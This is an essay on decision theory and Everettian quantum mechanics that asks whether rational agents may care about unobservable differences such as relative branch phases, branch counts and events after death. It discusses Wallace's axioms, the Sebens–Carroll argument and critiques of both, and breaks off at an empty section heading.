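# Should an agent ignore differences it cannot observe? Branch phases, events after death and quantum suicide

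## Preferences, observations and branching worlds

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between options, given what it believes and wants. Most options differ in ways the agent will eventually notice, such as how damp a flat is or how much an investment pays. Some differ only in ways the agent will never observe. Decision theorists and philosophers of physics still disagree about whether a rational agent may care about such differences.

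A will is the everyday example. A widow has to leave her savings to her granddaughter or to a cousin she hardly knows. She signs the papers in private and tells nobody. The rest of her life will be the same whichever name she writes, and she will never see anyone spend the money. Few people would call her irrational for caring who gets it.

The quantum example comes from many-worlds (or Everettian) quantum mechanics. On this view the quantum state never collapses, and every outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch, a part of the quantum state that behaves like a separate, nearly classical world. A physicist can prepare an electron in two different ways before she measures its spin, which comes out "up" or "down" along any axis she picks. Both preparations lead to a branch where she sees "up" and a branch where she sees "down", in the same proportions. They differ only by a minus sign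 between the two parts of the quantum state, which in practice nobody in either branch will ever detect. Hardly anyone would care about the minus sign. But if the reason is simply that the physicist cannot observe it, the same reason applies to the widow, where it looks much less convincing.

### Preferences and the observation-centred rule

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), preference is a comparative attitude: to prefer option A to option B is to find A more desirable, or more worth choosing. An agent is indifferent when it finds each at least as good as the other. Options lead to outcomes. Under the orthodox theory, expected utility theory, the agent attaches a number to each outcome, its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, counting each outcome in proportion to its probability:

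$$EU(A)=\sum_k p_A(o_k)\,u(o_k)$$

Here $p_A(o_k)$ is the probability that option A leads to outcome $o_k$, and $u(o_k)$ is the utility of that outcome. The utilities come from the agent's preferences between gambles. Suppose someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least and Bangkok in between. We can set the utility of Cardiff at 1 and of Amsterdam at 0. If she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The procedure doesn't limit what her preferences can be about. A utility function can express concern for strangers or moral rules as well as for her own comfort, and the encyclopedia describes the belief that utility must be selfish as a common misconception.

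The observation-centred rule is a restriction on such preferences. Let an observation history $h$ be everything that the agent perceives, in order, from the choice to its last moment of awareness, including things that it later forgets. Let $w_A(h)$ be the total probability of all the outcomes of A in which the agent lives through $h$. These histories, each with its number, make up the weighted set of observation histories that A gives the agent. The rule is then:

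> If $w_A(h)=w_B(h)$ for every observation history $h$, the agent must be indifferent between A and B.

Taken literally, the rule would never apply, because the agent remembers which option it chose. So $h$ must exclude the memory of the choice and any peace of mind the choice brings. The widow's two wills then give her the same weighted set, and the rule requires her to be indifferent between them. A history cut short by death still counts at its full weight, so an option that makes death next week more likely changes the weighted set, and the rule allows the agent to dislike it. The rule does not constrain preferences between options whose weighted sets differ. An agent that wants only pleasant sensations can obey it, and so can one that wants only varied sensations.

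### One measurement, two branches

The physicist Hugh Everett proposed the many-worlds interpretation in 1957. *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), the physicist Lev Vaidman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides it into two parts. The first is the physical theory that the universe has a quantum state, which always evolves by the Schrödinger equation, even during measurements. The second connects that state with human experience, and includes the concept of "worlds". Vaidman defines a world as the totality of macroscopic objects in a definite, classically described state. He accepts that this definition is not exact but is good enough for all practical purposes.

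Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, a critical study of work by the philosopher David Wallace, describes a measurement as nothing more than an interaction that correlates a device with the thing it measures. For the electron, the state before the measurement is

$$\big(\alpha\,|{\uparrow}\rangle+\beta\,|{\downarrow}\rangle\big)\;|\text{device ready}\rangle\;|\text{observer ready}\rangle$$

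The symbol $|\ldots\rangle$ stands for a state, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are complex numbers, the amplitudes, with $|\alpha|^2+|\beta|^2=1$. A working device goes from "ready" to "reads up" if the spin is up, and to "reads down" if the spin is down. An observer who looks at the device comes to see whatever it reads. The Schrödinger equation is linear, which means that a sum of states evolves into the sum of what each would have become on its own. The state after the measurement is therefore

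$$\alpha\,|{\uparrow}\rangle\,|\text{reads up}\rangle\,|\text{sees up}\rangle\;+\;\beta\,|{\downarrow}\rangle\,|\text{reads down}\rangle\,|\text{sees down}\rangle$$

In a theory with collapse, one of the two terms disappears at this stage, but Everett kept both. Each term is a branch containing a version of the observer who remembers the time before the measurement and has seen one definite result. As long as the two terms do not interfere, each evolves as though the other did not exist, so neither version feels a split. An agent's successors are the later people, in any branch, who are psychologically continuous with the agent now, so the observer here has two successors.

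The weight of a branch is the squared magnitude of its amplitude, so the "up" branch has weight $|\alpha|^2$ and the "down" branch has weight $|\beta|^2$. If $\alpha=\sqrt{1/3}$ and $\beta=\sqrt{2/3}$, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3.

A complex number has an angle as well as a size. If $\alpha=|\alpha|e^{i\theta}$ and $\beta=|\beta|e^{i\varphi}$, the relative phase of the two branches is the difference $\varphi-\theta$. The weights are the squared sizes, so they do not depend on the phase, but the results of some measurements do. Suppose an electron has weights of one half each and has not yet interacted with any device. With a relative phase of zero, its state is $(|{\uparrow}\rangle+|{\downarrow}\rangle)/\sqrt2$. With a relative phase of half a turn, it is $(|{\uparrow}\rangle-|{\downarrow}\rangle)/\sqrt2$, which contains the minus sign of the physicist's example. A measurement along the vertical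 axis gives the same weights for both states. If the device is turned on its side, the plus state always gives one result and the minus state always gives the other. The phase makes a difference because the two parts of the state can still interfere, which means that they reinforce each other for one result and cancel for the other.

The same trick fails once traces of the result have spread into the device, the observer and the surrounding air. Chua and Chen (2023), in *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse*, go through the standard calculation. Let $|E_\uparrow\rangle$ and $|E_\downarrow\rangle$ be the states of everything apart from the electron in the two branches. A table called the reduced density matrix contains all that measurements on the electron alone could reveal:

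$$\rho=\begin{pmatrix}|\alpha|^2 & \alpha\beta^*\,\langle E_\downarrow|E_\uparrow\rangle\\ \alpha^*\beta\,\langle E_\uparrow|E_\downarrow\rangle & |\beta|^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are on the diagonal. The relative phase appears only in the other two entries, through $\alpha\beta^*=|\alpha||\beta|e^{i(\theta-\varphi)}$, which is multiplied by the overlap between the two environment states. Air molecules scatter differently off a pointer at "up" and a pointer at "down", so the two environment states become nearly orthogonal within a very short time. Their overlap shrinks in proportion to $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a timescale that depends on the system, and the entries containing the phase go to zero with it. This process, in which contact with the environment makes interference between branches negligible, is called decoherence. The phase remains in the combined state of the system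 and environment, spread over an enormous number of particles.

According to the Born rule, the probability of an outcome equals the weight of its branch. In a single-world theory, this probability is how likely the outcome is to occur. In Everett's theory every outcome occurs, so it is not obvious what the probability means. Vaidman imagines an experimenter who takes a sleeping pill and is carried to room A or room B according to the result of a quantum measurement. Each successor, on waking with his eyes still shut, can sensibly wonder which room he is in, and should set his confidence according to the branch weights. Vaidman grants that this last step is a postulate. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, does not appeal to uncertainty. She argues that a rational agent cares about all her future branches, and that the numbers that look like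 probabilities measure how much she cares about each. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, tries to prove that rational agents must act as if the weights were probabilities. Mandolesi replies that the proof's axioms are not reasonable enough that every rational agent must accept them.

In practice all three proposals lead the agent to the same calculation. It maximises expected utility with branch weights where the probabilities used to be:

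$$EU(A)=\sum_i |\alpha_i|^2\,u(o_i)$$

Wallace points out that an agent who does this will choose between bets exactly as would someone who believed in a single world and treated the same numbers as chances. The observation-centred rule also carries over to a branching world, where $w_A(h)$ is the total weight of the branches in which a successor of the agent lives through $h$. The physicist's two preparations both give weight 1/2 to seeing "up" and 1/2 to seeing "down", so the rule requires her to be indifferent to the minus sign.

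### Four kinds of unobservable difference

The minus sign and the widow's money escape observation for unrelated reasons, and these two cases do not exhaust the possibilities.

Some differences exist only in the description. Multiplying an entire quantum state by $e^{i\gamma}$ rotates every amplitude by the same angle. This leaves all the weights and relative phases unchanged, so no measurement could detect it, and physicists treat the two expressions as descriptions of one state. Caring about an overall phase would be like caring whether a hill is 300 metres or 984 feet high. Wallace rules out such preferences with his axiom of state supervenience, which requires an agent's preferences between acts to depend only on the physical state in which the acts leave its branch.

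*Probability in the Everett World*, a commentary on Wallace and Greaves, considers the principle that an agent should be indifferent between options that produce the same global state. The principle needs careful wording, because the winning and losing branches of a bet both belong to one global state. An agent whose preferences attached only to global states would therefore not mind whether it won or lost, and nobody could infer its beliefs from its bets. This objection counts against applying the principle to the results within one option, but not to comparisons between options. An agent can prefer winning to losing and still assign a single value to each global state by adding up the weighted utilities of its branches, as the expected utility formula does.

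Relative phases between decohered branches are physical facts, but nobody can detect them in practice. In *On the Hardness of Detecting Macroscopic Superpositions*, Aaronson, Atia and Susskind (2020) proved that any machine able to distinguish two superpositions of Schrödinger's cat, "alive plus dead" ($\psi$) and "alive minus dead" ($\phi$), could, with small additions, also bring a dead cat back to life. Suppose the machine writes 0 in a register when given $\psi$ and 1 when given $\phi$. Up to a factor of $\sqrt2$, a live cat is the sum $\psi+\phi$ and a dead cat is the difference $\psi-\phi$. Running the machine on a dead cat, reversing the sign of the part whose register holds 1, and then running the machine backwards turns the difference into the sum, which is a live cat. The procedure takes two runs of the machine and one extra operation.

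The implication also holds in reverse, except that a process that turns "alive" into "dead" and "dead" into *minus* "alive" need not give any power to detect the phase. This exception hardly matters for cats, because anyone can tell a live cat from a dead one and so correct the minus sign. Aaronson and colleagues also showed that a partial ability to detect the phase brings a partial ability to revive the cat. Nobody can therefore detect the phase in a world where death is permanent, though the obstacle is technological. Laboratories have made some progress towards larger superpositions. Vaidman's entry cites one of a vibrating object with $10^{16}$ atoms, which he places only at the threshold of the macroscopic.

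No inhabitant of a branch directly sees features of the whole set of branches, such as their number or their weights. Vaidman writes that he would see the same brightness however tiny the weight of his own branch. People learn about weights indirectly, from the statistics of repeated measurements. Wallace argues that there is no number of branches to learn, because branching goes on continuously and the count depends on how finely one divides the state. In his *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* he adds that an agent who cared about branching as such would have to keep track of every quantum decay around it, even though none of them detectably affects it.

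Yet a preference about the whole set of branches makes sense. Adlam's *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) reports the philosopher Huw Price's remark that branching provides "a new locus for possible preferences". A person might want none of her successors to suffer terribly, however small the branch's weight, even though no single successor could check whether that wish had been fulfilled.

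Other people can observe what happens after the agent's death, but the agent cannot. The granddaughter will know whether she received the money. The case does not depend on quantum mechanics, but it has a branching-world version in quantum suicide, a thought experiment in which a measurement determines whether the experimenter dies.

An argument about one of these kinds need not carry over to another. An agent can safely ignore an overall phase because there is nothing there to care about, but that reasoning does not apply to relative phases. For branching, Wallace appeals to the limits of control. Branching happens everywhere and never stops, so nobody could act on a preference about it, whereas the widow can act on hers with a pen. The most tempting general argument, that an agent should ignore any difference none of its successors can detect, supports a bad betting strategy. Wallace records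 it as the usual rationale for branch counting, which counts every branch equally because no copy can detect its own weight. An agent persuaded by this would treat a measurement with two results as an even bet when one result had a weight of only one in a million, and the record of quantum experiments goes heavily against such bets.

*Are you more real if you're really forgetful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how easily one kind of difference can be mistaken for another. It models an observer as registering a few coarse variables, each a function of many more low-level ones. It then likens the many low-level states that fit her observations to universes that differ only by a choice of gauge, which is a matter of description, and goes on to details she once saw but has since forgotten. The post is about where an observer should consider herself to exist, not what she should want. Confusing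 these differences would be just as risky for preferences, because a dog that ran across the yard yesterday was real even if everyone has forgotten it.

### Two claims about rational indifference

Discussions of these cases often conflate two claims. The first is that if an agent cares only about its own observations, it must be indifferent to differences it will never observe. The second is that a rational agent must care only about its own observations.

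The conditional claim takes one line to prove. Split each outcome into a pair $(h,r)$, where $h$ is the agent's observation history and $r$ is the rest of the world. If the agent cares only about observations, its utility $u(h,r)$ depends on $h$ alone and can be written $v(h)$. Then

$$EU(A)=\sum_{h,r}p_A(h,r)\,v(h)=\sum_h w_A(h)\,v(h)$$

and two options with the same weighted set of histories have the same expected utility. The claim is thus nearly true by definition. It is only nearly true because an agent could care about nothing but observations and still add them up in some other way. A branch counter may prefer A to B although the weights match, because A leads to more successors who have pleasant experiences. Such an agent breaks the observation-centred rule without caring about anything beyond what its successors observe. The proof needs the further premise that the agent counts each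 history by its probability or its branch weight.

The demand is the disputed claim, and it does not follow from expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. The axioms of expected utility theory concern how preferences fit together. For example, they require that preferences not run in a circle, and the usual defence of this is the money pump. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to get A back, ending where she began with less money. The widow's preference that her granddaughter inherit does not put her in this danger, because she might pay a solicitor to correct a slip in the will but would have no reason to keep trading after that.

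A better argument for the demand is that it would help keep expected utility theory from becoming empty. If agents may describe outcomes in as much detail as they like, one can fit almost any behaviour to the theory, and it stops being a standard that anyone could fail to meet. Some decision theorists therefore want to limit which outcomes an agent may reasonably tell apart, and "Never distinguish outcomes that you could not observe to be different" would be such a limit. But the worry about emptiness gives no reason to draw the line at what agents can observe. The widow's preference is stable, she can explain it, and we can use it to predict which name she will write.

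Wallace's formal framework contains both sorts of indifference, one built into a definition and one imposed as a requirement. He groups quantum states into macrostates, and macrostates into rewards, where a reward is a set of states between which the agent has no preference. Someone about to receive a million dollars does not mind the colour of the cheque, so cheques of every colour fall within the same reward. The agent is indifferent between states in the same macrostate by construction. If the agent does care about some difference there, Wallace says, the theorist has drawn the macrostates too coarsely. By the same logic, a widow who cares about her granddaughter's inheritance has two rewards where an observation-centred agent has one.

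Branching indifference, the axiom that an agent does not care about an act that leaves it within the same reward, is meant to constrain what a rational agent may want. Wallace defends it with arguments about physics and agency. Mandolesi objects that Wallace never characterises "reward" in enough detail and relies on different readings of the word to justify different axioms. If a reward is any set of outcomes the agent happens to be indifferent between, the axiom is close to a tautology, but if it is something like a sum of money, the axiom forbids a preference that a person could have.

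## The argument for ignoring branch phases

### When a phase is worth money

Whether the physicist should mind the minus sign in her electron's state depends on what will happen to the electron next. Call the two results of a vertical measurement 0 and 1, and let the relative phase be any angle $\theta$:

$$|\psi_\theta\rangle=\frac{|0\rangle+e^{i\theta}|1\rangle}{\sqrt2}$$

Measuring 0 against 1 gives each result a weight of one half whatever $\theta$ is. A sideways measurement distinguishes the plus and minus states, $|\pm\rangle=(|0\rangle\pm|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. The amplitude for plus is $(1+e^{i\theta})/2$, and its squared size is

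$$w(+)=\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}=\cos^2\frac{\theta}{2}$$

A quarter turn gives plus a weight of one half, midway between certainty at a phase of zero and impossibility at half a turn.

Suppose someone offers the physicist 100 dollars if a sideways measurement gives plus. Even if she cares only about the money, she should much prefer a phase of zero, which always wins, to a half turn, which always loses. She wants the phase only as a means to the money. The observation-centred rule allows this preference because the two preparations now give her different weighted sets of histories.

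Now let the electron leave a trace in its surroundings before anyone measures it sideways. The state becomes $(|0\rangle|E_0\rangle+e^{i\theta}|1\rangle|E_1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. Write $r$ for the overlap $\langle E_1|E_0\rangle$ of the two environment states, and take it to be a real number for simplicity. The entries of the electron's reduced density matrix that contain the phase shrink in proportion to $r$, and the weight of plus becomes

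$$w(+)=\frac{1+r\cos\theta}{2}$$

When $r=1$ there is no trace and the earlier formula applies. When $r=0.01$ the weight of plus lies between 0.495 and 0.505, so the best phase is worth one dollar more than the worst. When $r=0$ the phase no longer appears in the matrix and has no effect on the value of this bet.

The phase still exists in the larger state. Anyone who could test the electron and its environment together for the plus state $(|0\rangle|E_0\rangle+|1\rangle|E_1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ would again find it with weight $\cos^2(\theta/2)$. An extreme case is Wigner's friend, a thought experiment that the physicist Eugene Wigner published in 1961. The friend measures an electron inside a sealed laboratory while Wigner waits outside. On Everett's view, there are then two branches, one in which the friend has seen 0 and one in which she has seen 1. Suppose that Wigner can perform the joint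 test on the whole laboratory, friend included, and has promised her 100 dollars if he finds the plus state. Neither version of the friend can discover $\theta$ from anything in her own branch, but both have a reason to want it to be zero, because Wigner is then certain to pay.

A phase that no successor can detect may therefore still affect what later successors receive. It stops being useful only if nobody will ever recombine the branches. Wigner would need extraordinary equipment to recombine them. A theorem by Aaronson, Atia and Susskind implies that a machine that could tell his plus state from his minus state could also turn a friend who remembers seeing 0 into one who remembers seeing 1.

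Wallace excludes acts that merge branches from his decision theory because, he argues, no agent confined to one branch can perform them. His formal definition of an available act includes an irreversibility condition, which rules out acts that take mutually exclusive events to overlapping ones. The informal argument does not apply to Wigner, who is not confined to either of his friend's branches. The case for ignoring phases therefore covers only agents whose branches no outside observer can merge.

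Mandolesi questions whether even these agents can safely ignore phases. Decoherence makes $r$ tiny but not zero, and physicists usually ignore the remaining interference because its weight is so small. But an agent who has not yet accepted the Born rule has no reason to treat small weights as unimportant. Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, derive the Born rule from a principle about belief and face a similar charge of circularity. They reply that how distinct worlds emerge from the quantum state is a metaphysical question, and they assume that someone can answer it. The objection is serious, but it applies to more than phases. An agent who refused to discount tiny weights would have trouble making any decision, because she would also have to worry about the faint tail that, on Mandolesi's account, a typical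 quantum state has in nearly every macroscopic situation.

### From one branch to all of them

If no recombination is possible, Wallace's axioms imply that an agent should be indifferent to phases. Suppose an agent begins in state $\psi$ and performs an act $U$, a measurement with a bet on it. It leaves one successor in a branch $\psi_0$, where he has won 100 dollars, and another in a branch $\psi_1$, where he has won nothing. Let $P_\theta$ be a further act that leaves the first branch alone and multiplies the second by $e^{i\theta}$:

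$$U\psi=\psi_0+\psi_1,\qquad P_\theta U\psi=\psi_0+e^{i\theta}\psi_1$$

The derivation has four steps.

1. A reward is a subspace of states, and a subspace that contains $\psi_1$ also contains $e^{i\theta}\psi_1$. The second successor therefore stays within the same reward, and by branching indifference he does not care whether $P_\theta$ happens.
2. The first successor does not care either, because $P_\theta$ does nothing in his branch.
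3. Diachronic consistency requires that if every successor finds one continuation at least as good as another, the original agent must agree. Here each continuation is at least as good as the other for every successor. The original agent must therefore be indifferent between $U$ alone and $U$ followed by $P_\theta$.
4. The physicist does not add the minus sign afterwards. She prepares the electron with it, which is a different act, $U'$. If $U'\psi=P_\theta U\psi$, state supervenience requires her to rank $U'$ against $U$ exactly as she ranks $U$ followed by $P_\theta$ against $U$. She must therefore be indifferent between the two preparations.

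With more branches, the agent can change one phase at a time. Wallace's ordering axiom makes indifference transitive, so the agent is also indifferent between the first state in the series and the last. The name "branching indifference" is a little misleading because, as Mandolesi points out, the formal axiom never mentions branching and covers any act that leaves a branch within its reward.

The argument assumes that the agent can do nothing, perform one act after another, and apply $P_\theta$ across both branches at once. Shifting a phase is physically easy, because an energy difference of one joule between two branches turns their relative phase about $10^{33}$ times a second. Choosing a particular value is harder, and no real agent could hold $\theta$ steady. Wallace allows for this by treating preferences as dispositions. For example, he expects never to have to choose between the presidency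 of the World Bank and the deputy leadership of al-Qaeda, but he knows which he would prefer.

The fourth step also requires the two final states to be identical in every detail. They differ if a dial in the laboratory still shows how the physicist prepared the electron, so she must first get rid of that record.

Wigner's friend shows why the ban on recombination matters. If her branches can be recombined, the version of her who saw 1 has a stake in $\theta$, even though changing it would alter nothing in her own branch. Her prospects then depend on more than the state of that branch, so the first step of the argument fails.

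### Erasing a phase, or leaving it in the environment

Wallace's own proof deals with phases by erasing them. He compares two games played on a system with amplitudes $\alpha$ for 0 and $\beta$ for 1. Game A pays a reward on 0, and game B pays the same reward on 1. His erasure axiom assumes that for any two states within the same reward there are acts that take both to a single state, as when someone throws the apparatus away without noting the result. After erasure the games leave

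$$\text{A: }\ \alpha|e\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\beta|e'\rangle|\text{no reward}\rangle$$
$$\text{B: }\ \beta|e\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\alpha|e'\rangle|\text{no reward}\rangle$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the blank states that remain. If $\alpha=\beta$, these are the same state, so state supervenience makes the agent indifferent between them. The successors did not care about the erasure, and so by diachronic consistency the agent is indifferent between the original games too.

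Suppose instead that $\alpha=1/\sqrt2$ and $\beta=i/\sqrt2$. The weights are still equal, but the relative phases of the two final states are half a turn apart. Wallace covers this case in a clause: "phase differences too can be erased." The erasing acts must therefore make the phases match as well as everything else. Indifference to phases is a special case of what he calls the equivalence lemma, the general result that an agent must be indifferent between any two acts that give the same weight to each reward.

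Sebens and Carroll reach a similar conclusion from a principle about what an observer should believe. Their Epistemic Separability Principle applies to someone who knows that several observers are having experiences identical to hers but doesn't know which of them she is. Under the principle, her confidence in being any one of them must not depend on the state of the environment. In the quantum version, the probability she assigns to a recorded result may depend only on the reduced density matrix of herself and the detector, which contains no relative phases after decoherence. The phase factor can also be assigned to the environment, since $e^{i\theta}|1\rangle|E_1\rangle$ is the same vector as $|1\rangle\big(e^{i\theta}|E_1\rangle\big)$, and the principle requires the observer to ignore the environment.

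Their argument for equal weights illustrates the principle. An observer called Alice has measured a spin with a device but has not looked at the result. One display shows "up" or "down", and a second shows a heart for up and a diamond for down. In an alternative set-up, the second display shows a diamond for up and a heart for down.

Alice's confidence in "up" and "down" must be the same under both wirings, since the state of Alice and the first display is the same either way. Her confidence in "heart" must also be the same under both. But the heart appears with up under the first wiring and with down under the second, so her confidence in "heart" must equal both her confidence in "up" and her confidence in "down". Up and down are therefore equally likely, and each gets one half. Sebens and Carroll extend the proof to any number of branches with arbitrary phases.

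This proof has an advantage over erasure because it doesn't require anyone to destroy a record. But it assumes that the reduced density matrix is the right description of a part of the world, which textbooks usually justify with the Born rule. Sebens and Carroll justify this differently. The matrices for the parts, together with the facts about how the parts are connected, determine the whole state, and each matrix determines how its part will evolve in isolation. They describe this as a first pass and don't claim that the reduced density matrix is the only description that would work.

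The principle also constrains only Alice's beliefs. It implies that the phase is not evidence about which branch she is in, but she could still know the phase and want it to be different. Ruling that out requires the further assumption that she values only what happens within branches. Before the measurement, moreover, Alice may know the whole quantum state and have nothing to be uncertain about. Sebens and Carroll say that the link between credences after a measurement and decisions before it still needs to be made firmer. Wallace's axioms apply directly to preferences, so they could support a stronger conclusion, but they are also open to more objections.

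### Do the axioms assume the answer?

Mandolesi's complaint about the word "reward" bears on the first step of the derivation. If a reward includes everything that affects the agent's preferences, then $P_\theta$ leads to a different reward for an agent who cares about phases, and branching indifference does not apply. Anyone who says the reward is the same has already assumed that she doesn't care about phases. Mandolesi makes this charge of circularity about acts that create branches, where it seems right.

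For phases, though, it can be avoided. Within the second branch, $P_\theta$ changes only the overall phase, so in Wallace's formal theory $\psi_1$ and $e^{i\theta}\psi_1$ describe the same state. State supervenience then implies that $P_\theta$ is better than doing nothing if and only if doing nothing is better than $P_\theta$. Both cannot be true, so the successor is indifferent. This argument does not use rewards. An extra branching does change the physical state, so no similar argument works for it.

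Mandolesi also objects to treating rewards as subspaces. A subspace that contains two states contains every superposition of them, so an agent who is indifferent between the two must be indifferent between either one and any superposition of them. The sideways bet shows that this can fail. An electron in state 0 or state 1 wins the bet with weight one half, so the physicist should be indifferent between those states. But the physicist should strongly prefer the plus state, a superposition of the two that always wins. Wallace's framework excludes this example because it requires events to be mutually exclusive in the way that macroscopic facts are, and "spin up" and "spin sideways" are not.

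For decohered branches, Mandolesi cites a rule suggested by the philosopher Adam Elga, under which a student prefers physics to history but would most like to have one successor study each. Wallace had already replied to Elga that if the successor assigned history would switch to physics given the chance, the student's preferences conflict with those of his future self. Wallace added that if the successor would not switch, he values history chosen by a quantum process more than history as such, and these can be two different rewards in the theory.

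Whether or not this reply succeeds, the student's preference gives him no reason to care about phases. He wants there to be a physicist in one branch and a historian in another, and there are at every value of $\theta$. The derivation also doesn't need the disputed assumption. The winning and losing branches belong to different rewards, and the derivation requires only that rotating a branch's phase doesn't change which reward the branch belongs to.

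Mandolesi's criticism of erasure is the most damaging to Wallace's larger project. Branches stay separate because the environment keeps records of what happened in each. Erasure requires two states with different histories to become identical down to the last particle, which means destroying those records. Mandolesi finds a contradiction if agents in different branches can always combine their acts. Suppose one act takes a "heads" branch to a certain blank state and another takes a "tails" branch to the same blank state. If the branches coexist and their inhabitants perform these acts together, the combined act sends two orthogonal states to the same state, which no process that obeys the Schrödinger equation can do. He adds that wiping every trace of a bet, including the agent's memory of it, might take so much time and work that the agent would object to the procedure itself.

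Wallace defends erasure by arguing that agents lack the fine control to know which erasing act they perform, so if any are available, all should count as available. This may justify assuming a choice among erasures, but it does not explain how anyone could erase the records left in scattered air molecules. The proof of the Born rule needs erasure throughout, whereas the case for ignoring phases needs it only when comparing two ways of preparing the electron, and only to remove the trace of the preparation. The first three steps need no erasure because rotating the phase of a branch destroys no record.

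Jansson argues in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability* that the axiom of state supervenience is either unjustified or already assumes something about probability. Wallace briefly defends the axiom by saying that preferences depend on the actual physical state. Jansson replies that they depend on the state the agent is in when she chooses, whereas the axiom compares agents who start in different states, and may have different evidence, but whose acts lead to the same results.

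She illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends entirely on how someone sets up the toss. An agent who has seen 900 heads in 1,000 tosses will bet on heads, but she would have bet on tails if the same set-up had given 900 tails. The agent knows that at most one of these policies matches the real chance, but neither is irrational. Jansson then imagines an Everettian called Everley in a freak branch, where 1,000 measurements with equally weighted outcomes have given one result 900 times. Everley sets her confidence in that result at 0.9 for the next measurement. Anyone who calls her irrational must already assume that branch weights are the chances, which is what Wallace set out to prove.

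This is a strong objection to the proof of the Born rule, but it has little force against indifference to phases, because the derivation of indifference compares acts open to one agent, in one starting state, with one body of evidence. Jansson explicitly does not challenge the comparisons that Everley makes within a single starting state. Even strange measurement results would not change this. Suppose Everley had seen 900 zeros in 1,000 measurements on electrons with a phase of zero, and only 500 in 1,000 on electrons with a phase of half a turn. She might conclude that the phase affects how much each result should count. But she could also add the half turn after the measurement, when none of her successors would care about it, and diachronic consistency would then require her not to care either.

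### Preferences about the whole wavefunction

The argument therefore depends mostly on diachronic consistency, which Mandolesi argues combines two ideas. One is that an agent should not be in conflict with her later selves. The other, which he calls branch independence, is that a choice within one branch should ignore what exists in the others.

Mandolesi tests branch independence with a pair of bets on an even quantum measurement. Bet A pays 1,000 dollars on up and costs 100 on down. Bet B pays 1,000 on up and nothing on down. Suppose a bettor prefers bet A to not betting. Branch independence then requires the bettor to prefer playing B, followed by A in the losing branches, to playing B alone. Yet both plans lead to some successors who have won 1,000 dollars, and only the longer plan leads to any who have lost money. To prefer the longer plan, the bettor must think that the second round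 makes the winners count for more in total. Mandolesi finds nothing in Everettian physics that requires this belief before the Born rule is in place.

Branch independence matters even more for phases. A relative phase is a relation between two branches, not a property of either, so an axiom that bases the agent's preferences on judgements about one branch at a time excludes relative phases from the start.

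Wallace defends the axiom by describing what happens to agents who violate it. One example is a rule, which the philosopher David Albert proposed as a joke, that branches count for more where the agent is fatter. Someone who follows it doesn't mind whether he diets. But he wants his winning successors to gain weight and his losing successors to get thinner, and he might hire minders to make sure they do. Because branching happens everywhere, such conflicts would multiply until rational action became impossible.

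An agent can care about phases without being in conflict with her successors. Suppose that she wants the relative phase of her branches to be zero, and that each of her successors remembers and shares this wish. They all agree about what would be best, so she has no reason to constrain them. Wallace's formalism still excludes her, because it defines a successor's preferences by the state of the successor's own branch, and that state is the same at every value of $\theta$. She breaks the axiom without the conflict that was supposed to make breaking it irrational. Wallace could still object that nobody can act on a wish about something that changes so fast, an argument he also makes about branching in general.

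Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, defends her right to the preference. His principle is "Where goes ontology, there a possible preference", meaning that an agent may care about anything real. If Everett is right, that includes the whole wavefunction. Decision theory does not require the agent to experience the outcome, so she may also care about events after her death. Price adds that "maximise expected utility with branch weights" is itself a way of ranking whole wavefunctions. Someone who ranks them differently has made no mistake that the rule could correct.

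His example of an inheritance shows how a whole can be worse even when none of its parts is worse. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child gets less under the second will and six get more, but many people would choose the first because it is fair. Fairness is a relation between the children's shares, just as a phase is a relation between branches.

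In reply to Price's worries about fairness between branches, Wallace says that an agent who hates to see one successor suffer for the benefit of the rest can give suffering a very large negative utility. The ordinary formula will then reject most such trades. This doesn't help with phases, because no outcome inside a branch contains the phase, so the agent has nothing to assign the utility to. Wallace also replies more generally to people who hold that any transitive ordering of acts is rational. Even in a deterministic world, he says, an agent needs diachronic consistency, must value a state the same under different descriptions, and must have preferences that someone could at least approximately act on. An agent who cares about relative phases can meet the second condition, since a change of relative phase is a real physical change, but she has more trouble showing that anyone could act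 on her preferences, even approximately.

Some later work defends the decision-theoretic programme by reinterpreting the branches. The philosopher Alastair Wilson argued in 2013 that only one's own branch is actual and the others are alternative possibilities. Mandolesi reports that Wilson rejects Wallace's arguments for branching indifference but defends the axiom on this basis. He also lists James Read's *In Defence of Everettian Decision Theory* (2018) among the works that find the general approach promising. If Wilson is right, a relative phase relates the actual world to possibilities that never came about. Price's principle covers only what is real, so it would give much less support to a preference about relative phase.

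Even on the ordinary picture, Price's reasons for caring about the wavefunction do not extend to phases. He considers the objection that a single-world theory would raise the same problem, since someone could care directly about objective chances. He replies that the two cases differ, partly because Everett's extra ontology consists largely of more of what people already care about, whereas chances are "something that only a metaphysician could love." In one of his examples, a swimmer who has lost a leg to a shark learns that the replacement will come from a complete copy of himself, who will wake up legless in another ward. He is uneasy about accepting it, even after hearing that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight. His unease is about the legless man, and changing the relative phase of the two wards would not affect any patient in either.

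## Branch number and branch weight

Changing the phase of a branch makes no difference to anyone in it, whereas adding a branch adds people, including another successor of the agent. Yet no successor can observe how many others there are. If an agent should ignore phases simply because nobody can observe them, she should also ignore the number of branches, and it is then hard to see why she should still consider their weights.

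### A million extra branches

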